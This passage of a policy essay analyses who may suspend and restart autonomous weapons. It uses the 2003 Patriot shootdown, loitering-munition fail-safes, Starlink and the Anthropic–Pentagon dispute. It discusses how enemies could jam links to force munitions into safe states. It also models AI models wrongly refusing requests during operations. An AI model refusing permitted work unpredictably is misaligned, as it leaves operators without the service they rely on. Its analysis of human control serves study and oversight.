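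The commander can send them to an empty field instead. At 50 metres a second, a munition takes about 4 minutes and 43 seconds to cross the box diagonally. If the field is in a corner, the most distant munition therefore has to stop searching shortly after the 35th minute. A field in the centre would halve the longest flight. Either plan needs spare battery power and working navigation, and someone has to confirm that the field is empty. When she plans the attack, the commander must also count the harm she expects from the safe state, even though the munitions will have stopped looking for targets by then.

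An enemy can also trigger a fail-safe deliberately. If the munitions hold fire when they lose their link, the enemy has a good reason to jam it. The Department of Defense directive requires tests against enemy countermeasures, and these should therefore measure how easily someone could force the weapon into its safe state. Designers can make this harder, but not impossible, by adding a second link or requiring more than one sign of trouble before an irreversible response.

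Jamming the 12 munitions in the 25th minute would lose at most 180 of their 480 minutes of combined search time. An army can often accept that loss, perhaps by sending more munitions later. For the ship's gun, a stop provoked by the enemy could be fatal, so the case for falling back on the crew is stronger. Removing the fail-safe from the munitions would deprive the enemy of an easy defence, but it would also mean more unsupervised attacks in places that civilians may have moved into. An enemy who shelters behind civilians breaks the law, but the attacker still has a duty to protect them.

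The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, in service from 1985, was designed so that a loss of contact would widen the authority to fire. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership could switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command had failed, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version without the crew but did not build it.

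Perimeter looks like a fail-safe because people set its condition and response beforehand. Its defenders can argue that it made nuclear war less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could wait, since a real attack would bring retaliation even if it killed her. But Perimeter's response was to make a launch possible when the people who normally controlled it could no longer be consulted. The crew remained as a last check, but they would have had very little information and perhaps no one to call.

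A drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact with its operator works on the same principle on a much smaller scale. Its commander decided beforehand what it would do, but that decision gives the drone more authority just when she can no longer correct a mistake. She therefore needs to know as much about the area and the likely targets as if she had launched an autonomous weapon with no communications link.

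## Who may suspend a system and who may return it to use

If that drone instead holds fire when it loses contact, someone has to decide what happens when the signal comes back. Someone has to make the same decision after every suspension, whether it stops one munition for seven minutes or a whole fleet for two years. Military rules tend to be clearer about stopping a weapon than about starting it again. In 2003 an American missile unit killed an American pilot because an officer's order to partly lift a suspension had a wider effect than the officer intended.

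### One weapon, one mode, one fleet

The smallest suspension pauses a single weapon during a mission. The operator usually holds this power and needs little evidence to use it, because a munition that pauses unnecessarily loses only some search time. Her command arrives within a few seconds if the link is working. The Department of Defense directive does not prohibit her from restarting a munition she paused. If she paused it for ten seconds to look at a truck, she is probably the right person to restart it.

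A larger suspension withdraws one function or mode across a unit. A commander might forbid automatic fire, for example, but let crews keep firing by hand. Whoever controls the unit's operations normally orders the suspension, after one serious accident or a run of smaller faults. It takes minutes or hours because the order goes out by radio or message and crews have to carry it out. A crew that is out of contact may miss it. If 57 of 60 batteries confirm the change within an hour, headquarters has to assume that the other three are still in the old mode.

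The largest suspensions ground a fleet or end the approval under which forces use a system. A service chief, a safety authority or the officials who approved the weapon may have this power, and some suppliers and allies can stop a system too. Every copy of a program has the same errors, so a single accident can be enough evidence to suspend them all. The order may take days to reach ships and depots, and a munition already in the air may never receive it.

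The directive names the officials who approve the fielding of a new weapon, but not those who may later suspend it or return it to use. It also doesn't specify whether a weapon stays in service while testers examine a change. Commanders can fill part of this gap with their general powers of command, but it is less clear whose consent they need before they return the weapon to use. Robert Work's principles for CNAS require commanders to take "appropriate action" on evidence that a weapon is behaving unexpectedly, but they also don't specify who decides whether the action was sufficient.

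### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later study of Patriot operators' vigilance, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the commanders apparently wanted a second look before any engagement. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

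| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby | No launch | No launch |
| Launchers ready | Fires if the operator authorises it | Fires unless the operator stops it |

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was finishing a bombing mission over south-central Iraq in an F/A-18. A Patriot battery called Echo saw what looked like a ballistic missile heading for its position, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relies on unnamed Army sources. The battalion's coordination centre saw the same track. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that US Central Command later concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

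The battalion's tactical director gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he wanted only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush. The first available launcher fired, and White was killed. Riggs's sources say two missiles launched before anyone could check whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

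There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference from radars, and *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how Patriot radars standing close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles. In Hawley's account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Riggs's sources believed that the radar had displayed the aircraft itself as a missile. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons operational risk* (2021) treats the cause of the hit as still unknown. Engineers would need to know the cause before they could repair the system, but the order to the launchers had the same effect in every account.

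As far as public evidence can show, moving the launchers from standby to ready let the battery fire automatically. Nobody had switched off the automatic mode, so the change did not turn it back on. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, does not mention the change, but it describes Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and notes that investigators often had too little data to determine exact causes. The panel's full report is classified. Hawley describes the change explicitly. The CNAS account agrees with him but rests partly on correspondence with him, so it adds little independent support. Army sources told Riggs, who published 13 years before Hawley, that the order in effect "cocked the gun" for an automated launch.

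An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The arrangement was more to blame, because it turned an order that sounded like preparation into an order to fire. If commanders had also put the batteries in semi-automatic mode, someone would have had to authorise the shot after the launchers were ready. That would have carried a different risk, since ballistic missile engagements are, in Hawley's view, too fast and complex for a person to control directly.

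About 100 miles to the south, another battery had orders to launch at a second supposed missile. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data and did not fire. The target was the other F/A-18 in White's flight, according to Riggs. The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the coordination centre. Echo had the authority to fire on its own in that situation, but its crew no longer trusted the system and held fire.

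Commanders then suspended much more than the launchers. They barred crews from using fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing recommended manual operation. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, imposed the strictest limit. Hawley reports that it withdrew their authority to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. If Riggs is right about Echo, either the Air Force had not issued that order by the next day or it had not reached the battery.

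A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. That could have been disastrous, because Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the Defense Science Board. The suspension did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles at those areas, which nobody could have counted on.

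Whether the record justified such a drastic suspension depends on what the errors are measured against. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board pointed out that 60 batteries operated among 41,000 coalition flights, which created perhaps millions of chances for error. The Board's count is reassuring about the danger to a pilot on any one flight, but the 18 per cent rate is the better guide for an officer deciding whether to let the system fire by itself, because it shows how often a launch was wrong.

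Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for any Patriot shot. The Air Force may have had good reasons to keep that authority for almost 14 years. But a suspension can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should if commanders don't set conditions for ending it.

### Why restarting needs its own authority

An operator can stop a munition because something looks odd, without knowing what is wrong. Restarting it implies that the danger has passed or is small enough to accept, which she may not be able to judge.

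Sometimes nobody knows what caused a fault. Before White's death, soldiers in Kuwait had seen false missiles on their screens, and a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, could not reproduce them. Engineers who can't reproduce a fault have trouble proving they have fixed it. Suppose a fault appears on one flight in 200. Even if a repair did nothing, a set of 20 test flights would still show no fault about 90 per cent of the time. The service would need about 600 flights without the fault to be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen. If engineers can trigger the fault at will, a few dozen tests may be enough.

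Armed forces sometimes return a system to use without knowing why it failed. The US Naval Air Systems Command grounded the V-22 Osprey aircraft after a crash killed eight people in November 2023. It lifted the order three months later, when officials knew which component had failed but not why. That can be reasonable if extra inspections and flight limits reduce the risk, but someone senior has to accept the remaining risk. A squadron commander who needs the aircraft that night is badly placed to make that judgement alone.

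Conditions can also change during the suspension; for example, civilians may move into the area. The original approval may no longer apply because its time limit has passed or engineers have altered the software. If a six-month approval ends while a counter-drone weapon is out of service, repairing the weapon does not renew the approval.

American civil aviation rules specify more clearly than the Pentagon's directive who may return a system to use. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified new flight-control software, pilot training and work on each aircraft. Airlines could not make that decision for their own aircraft. For individual aircraft, Part 43 of the US aviation regulations lists who may approve a return to service after maintenance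 and requires that person's signature in the records.

If operators needed a general's consent to end every pause, they would hesitate to pause anything. The power to restart a weapon should therefore depend on why someone stopped it. An operator who paused because she could not identify a truck can lift the pause once she has identified it. After a lost link, the mission commander should decide. If the software may be faulty, officials who can see the test evidence and have the authority to accept the risk should decide.

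### Permissions that come back too easily

In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli applies a similar distinction inside the weapon. He uses "permission state" to mean the set of actions that software may carry out without new human input. A munition might have permission to navigate, to track vehicles and to attack them. When its data link drops or its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, it should immediately lose permission to attack.

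If the software restores permission to attack as soon as one signal improves, such as when the link flickers back or the munition gets one clean position reading, the other evidence may still be bad. An enemy who can jam the link could then influence when the weapon may attack. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately," which means the software withdraws permission at once but does not restore it because of one improved signal alone.

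A thermostat uses the same idea when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it does not keep switching at 20. For a weapon, Oktenli would have designers define the evidence that each kind of action requires, such as a reliable position fix or a confirmed target. Regaining a lost permission would require evidence that lasts, an independent source, a new decision by the operator or a combination. The permission would also depend on the evidence behind it and lapse if the target track or the software version changed. Testers would attack the recovery process, for example with short bursts of jamming, and record when the weapon gains and loses each permission.

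The argument is sound, although the article contains no trial results and a waiting period has a drawback that Oktenli does not analyze. Suppose the 12 loitering munitions hold fire after five seconds without a signal and need a minute of steady signal before they may attack again. An enemy could then keep them on hold for the whole mission by jamming the link for only six seconds in every minute. Letting the operator decide works better here than a longer timer, because she could use one of the 54-second gaps to look at the evidence and restore permission.

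Units that lose contact for hours have a stronger objection to requiring fresh approval, because jamming could then keep a weapon out of action all day. Oktenli replies that leaving permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He wants designers to decide beforehand what a weapon may still do when its information is poor. It might keep navigating, watching and relaying data, and even keep attacking some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

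Who may restart a system should depend on which link has failed. A battery cut off from headquarters still has officers beside its launchers, and commanders can authorise them in advance to restart it. Echo's crew was in this position on 3 April and used its judgement well. A munition cut off from everyone should resume attacks by itself only if, before launch, a person could have approved the entire period of isolation. CNAS describes an American mine called CAPTOR, which sat in deep water and released a torpedo at enemy submarines but not at surface ships. Civilians were very unlikely to come within its reach however long it waited, which cannot be assumed for a munition covering 100 square kilometres of inhabited land.

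### A convoy in the search box

Suppose the link to the 12 munitions fails in the 12th minute of their 40-minute mission. The munitions circle and hold fire, as the commander arranged before launch. A civilian convoy enters the box in the 16th minute, while the operator can see nothing, and the link returns in the 19th.

If the signal alone restored permission to fire, a munition that had been following a vehicle near the road could dive at once and hit 30 seconds later, while the operator was still working through 12 video feeds. Instead, the munitions keep holding fire and send back pictures, now the quickest way to find out what has changed. No published rule prescribes the next checks, but the following would be reasonable.

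| What to check | Who checks | What keeps the munitions on hold |
|---|---|---|
| The link is steady and genuine, and all 12 munitions answer | Operator and signals staff | Gaps, signs of interference or a missing munition |
| Each munition knows its position and the time | Operator | An error large enough to put it outside the box |
| Software version, target type and mode are those approved | Operator | Any unexplained change |
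| Where the convoy is and where it is heading | Intelligence staff | Nobody can locate it |
| Targets found before or during the outage are still valid | Operator | An old track without a fresh sighting |
| Expected civilian harm and possible precautions | Commander, advised by her lawyer | Excessive harm, or a feasible precaution not yet taken |
| The mission's approval still covers what she now plans | Commander | A new area, time or target that it does not cover |

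The commander then decides whether to resume, because she set the original limits and is responsible for the attack. The operator should read back exactly what the command will do before it is sent. "Resume search" and "resume attacks" need to be separate commands, because combining them would recreate the problem that killed White.

If the staff work in parallel and finish in four minutes, attacks could resume in the 23rd minute with 17 minutes left. But a convoy driving straight across the box at 30 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes and exits in the 36th, so waiting for it would leave only four minutes. If its road runs along the southern edge, the commander could reopen only the northern half of the box and keep a munition's camera on the convoy in case it turns. If nobody can find the convoy, she should end the mission. The radar may then survive, which her superiors should expect from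 a rule that protects civilians when information is missing.

### Updates, reports and records

When engineers repair a fault with new software, the weapon that returns to service differs from the one officials approved. Retraining the munitions to recognise mobile cranes might make them worse at recognising fire engines. After such a change, the Department of Defense directive requires tests to confirm that critical safety features have not been weakened and to identify any new operating state (a condition the system can be in). The Pentagon's director of operational test can order extra tests for each new or revised state. Changes in how the system moves between states may require testers to examine the whole system again.

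These rules would suit a software change that altered what "ready" does. They fit the 2003 case less well, because commanders changed the procedure, not the software. Keeping launchers on standby in automatic mode gave the existing "ready" command a new role, and nobody appears to have tested whether officers understood it. The 2023 directive also requires displays to show clearly which actions the system will perform, and a warning that the launcher would fire as soon as it was ready might have saved White.

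An army should therefore test a procedural workaround on crews before relying on it, as it would an update, and keep checking after the repair. Lawmakers wanted the Army to send Congress test results that verified the Patriot fixes and to report yearly until it had solved the problem, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. The Army changed software, displays and training, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in operational tests of Patriot upgrades, especially when crews met situations they had not practised. *Machine Failing* argues that the main problem remained because contractors still designed such systems without enough early advice from the people who would operate them.

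Commanders can suspend a faulty mode in time only if they hear about the fault. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, sharing this information could have reduced the problem. Near misses therefore need reporting as much as deaths do. Work's principles for CNAS require an investigation of any unintended engagement against noncombatants. This would exclude the near misses, as well as White's death, because he was a combatant. A better rule would also cover friendly forces and any attack that someone stopped at the last moment.

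Investigators also need to know who restarted a weapon and what that person believed the command would do. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in Echo's battalion was working, which made an accurate reconstruction nearly impossible. In an earlier Modern War Institute article, Oktenli called for a control mechanism whose decisions reviewers can read in an after-action review. For a restart, the record should include the person's name, the time, the reason for the suspension, the checks and their results, the software version, and the system's mode before and after the command. If the battalion had kept such a record on 2 April, it would have shown the mode as "automatic" both before and after the command, and someone who had to fill it in before giving the order might have noticed that the mode would not change.

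## Suppliers, allies and political authorities that can stop a system

The people who suspended and restarted the Patriots in 2003 all belonged to the American armed forces. An army that rents its software, buys weapons abroad or fights beside allies also depends on people it cannot command. Some of them have a legal right to stop a system, and others have only the technical means.

### Legal right and technical ability

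Suppose a foreign company makes the 12 loitering munitions and also runs, on its own servers, the software that plans their missions.

| Means | Who holds it | Effect on the munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off hosted software | The company | Planning stops at once, but munitions already loaded with a mission can still fly |
| Usage terms | The company, through its contract | Nothing stops by itself, though the company can sue or end the contract |
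| Withheld updates | The company or its government | They still fly, but recognise new enemy equipment less and less well |
| Export conditions | The company's government | The army may not buy more or pass them to an ally, but those it has still work |
| Coalition veto | An ally | The ally's own forces take no part in the mission |

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had the technical means to cut off the services, and it had the right to do so because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In 2022, Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine. Switzerland could not disable the ammunition, but it had the right to refuse because Germany had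 agreed not to re-export the ammunition without Swiss consent.

A company might also shut down a system when it has no right to do so. A court could award the army damages a year later, but the mission would still have failed. A commander planning an attack therefore needs to know who is able to stop it as well as who is allowed to.

### Starlink near Crimea, 2022

Ukraine's forces rely heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022 they planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive drone boats guided over Starlink. They wrongly believed that Starlink was already on near the Crimean coast, and Musk refused their urgent request to extend coverage there. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to turn off coverage in the area, but Isaacson corrected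 this within days of the first extracts being published.

Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without the government's permission, and that he would have complied with an order from the president. If he was right about the sanctions, he lacked the authority to agree on his own. But his first reason was a judgement about escalation, which is normally for governments to make.

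Either way, a supplier's decision caused a military operation to fail without anyone switching anything off. The planners could have checked beforehand where coverage ended, as they would check a radio's range.

In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious case, citing people familiar with the order. It said Musk had told staff to cut existing Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, during a counter-offensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, units lost a service they were already using in battle, with little time to replace it.

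### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had contract terms to rely on but could not switch its system off. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or see directly how military users employed the model.

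In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Formal notices under two statutes followed in early March.

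The government argues that voters choose the people who decide how the armed forces fight, and that those people are already bound by law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. A practical worry is that an executive who could grant or refuse exceptions during a battle would have a say in operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, declared in court that Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Rita Lin, the judge in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

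Anthropic argues that a maker knows how its model fails and may refuse uses for which it is unreliable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in a public statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that some uses are beyond what current technology can do safely and reliably, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that a real saboteur would have accepted the terms quietly, and that the Pentagon could have ended the contract by ordinary means.

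The argument from reliability is strongest for weapons. If the maker of a rocket motor will not vouch for it in extreme cold, a commander would be wise to listen. The maker's view is not final, though, because the Pentagon's testers may know the conditions of use better. The limit on surveillance also rests partly on the argument that existing law was not written for what AI can do with data about Americans. That may well be true, but elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide what the law should permit. Anthropic could still decline to sell Claude for that purpose, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The lawsuits concerned how far the government could go beyond switching suppliers.

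### Two designations, two rulings

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | The designation falls, as do the government-wide ban and the ban on all commercial dealings | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

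Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it the notice and hearing the Constitution requires. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that the company could disable or alter Claude during operations. But the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

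National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court majority counted Anthropic's pre-delivery training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as a way to "manipulate" the product, which the second statute covers even without bad intent. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Judge Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain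 risk* reports.

A refusal trained into any model resembles a fail-safe that the supplier has set and the commander may not know about. The government tests each Claude model before deployment, but tests can miss rare refusals. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000. A test of 500 requests would have about a 61 per cent chance of showing no refusals, while a headquarters that makes 300 requests a day would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one refusal daily. An officer can write a report herself if the model refuses to draft it, but a crew that relies on the model for its ship's missile defence needs a backup that works immediately.

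The designation did not immediately end the Pentagon's own use of Claude either. Its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In September, FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* noted reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department, was using the company's newer Mythos model. If a supplier did have an off switch and used it, a customer that needs months to leave that supplier would be in serious trouble.

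On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

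### What NSPM-11 provides on suppliers

NSPM-11, which also ordered the update of the weapons directive, relies on contract clauses to keep suppliers from disabling the security agencies' AI systems. Such a clause gives the government a legal claim if a supplier interferes, but it does not remove any technical ability to interfere. Removing that ability would require software that runs on the government's own machines without contact with the supplier. The clause also does not oblige the supplier to sell the next version.

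A good reason to deny suppliers the power to shut down a system is that a company turning off a defective air-defence program may not know that missiles are on their way. But the supplier may be the first to learn of the defect. If a manufacturer discovers that a new version of its munitions mistakes fire engines for radar vehicles, the contract should require it to tell the army within hours, and should name an officer who can suspend their use based on that warning.

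### The red card

In a coalition air campaign, each country usually posts an officer to the headquarters that plans the strikes. This officer, known as the red card holder, can refuse to let her country's forces take part in a strike that would break its law or policy. Governments sometimes object at a higher level too, as France did when it held up attacks on bridges in Belgrade during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999.

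A red card keeps one country's forces out of a strike but does not necessarily stop it. If the Dutch refuse a target, the headquarters can assign it to another country's aircraft, unless the mission depends on something only the Dutch can provide. Civilians near the target may be no safer, although the refusal can prompt the other countries to reconsider the strike.

The card's holder also needs good information to know when to use it. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside caused a far larger blast than the planners had predicted, and at least 70 civilians died. The Netherlands had the right to refuse the strike, but a Dutch commission of inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager concluded in January 2025 that it had relied on its partners' intelligence without enough insight into it to assess the risk for itself.

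Shared targeting software could make this worse. NATO's military command acquired a version of Maven in 2025. If every ally sees the same proposal, a red card holder may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. She needs a separate source of information and enough time to review each proposal. At ten minutes a target, reviewing 50 proposals for her country's aircraft takes more than eight hours. If software raises the daily number to 200, one officer would need over 33 hours to review each day's list. Unless the headquarters treated her silence as a refusal, her veto would lapse whenever she fell behind.

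A country could instead have the software enforce some refusals automatically, such as never assigning its aircraft to attack a bridge. This is quick, but like any fail-safe it covers only the conditions someone wrote down. Even if the country's aircraft are kept out of a strike, its drones may have filmed the target and its analysts may have labelled the images. International law can hold a state responsible for knowingly helping another to commit an unlawful act, so a government that objects to a strike on legal grounds may need to withhold its data as well. That may be impossible once the software has merged the data with everyone else's, unless the system records where each item came from.

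### Europe's dependence on American systems

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. During the pause it also suspended Ukrainian users' access to a US government programme that supplies commercial satellite images, as the imagery company Maxar confirmed. The episode showed that an ally can cut off a hosted service remotely and almost immediately.

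Europeans then began to ask whether Washington could do the same to weapons they had bought. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, publicly regretted his part in choosing the American F-35 fighter and called American weapons a security risk. Others claimed that the aircraft had a "kill switch" that could disable it remotely. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied this, and no public evidence of such a switch has emerged. However, most buyers cannot inspect all of the aircraft's software to check for one.

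Nobody disputes that F-35 operators rely on the United States for spare parts, maintenance software and much of the work on the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. If Washington withheld these, the aircraft could still fly the next day. Over the following weeks and months, fewer would be fit to fly, and those that flew would be less able to recognise enemy radars. The operating government would have time to respond, unlike after a remote shutdown, but it might not be able to replace what was withheld before the war ended.

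An army can protect itself against remote shut-off by hosting the software in its own country and cutting the connection to the maker. To cope with withheld updates, it needs a stock of spare parts, the rights and data to modify the software, and engineers who know how to do it. It could test both protections by running a unit for a month without contact with the supplier and recording what fails. Buying from European suppliers removes the American veto, but European governments can still impose their own, as Switzerland did when it refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

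### What legislatures can require or forbid

A parliament is too slow to stop an attack, since a vote can take weeks and the 12 munitions finish in 40 minutes. But parliament can forbid a weapon, refuse to fund it, or set conditions that officials must meet before fielding it. It can also target a supplier, as Congress did in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which directed the Pentagon to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems.

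For conventional autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly asked for information, such as the annual reports on approvals that the 2025 act requires. No statute in force in mid-November 2026 banned these weapons or required a person to confirm each attack. The Senate's bill for 2027 would write the Pentagon's review process into law. Congress was also considering a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA. Depending on its final terms, the bill could give officials early warning of defects even where a contract doesn't provide for it.

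Even a precise legal limit can be waived. For years American law barred the export of cluster munitions if more than 1 per cent of their submunitions failed to explode. In 2023 President Biden used a power in another statute to waive that limit and send Ukraine shells with a failure rate that the Pentagon put at up to 2.35 per cent. A legislature that wants a limit on autonomous weapons to hold in wartime has to decide who may waive it, for how long, and whom they must tell.

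Legislation could also settle much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If Congress prohibited AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans, or autonomous attacks by systems that had not passed specified tests, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude those uses without a special term. The limits would apply to every supplier, including those willing to sell without restrictions.
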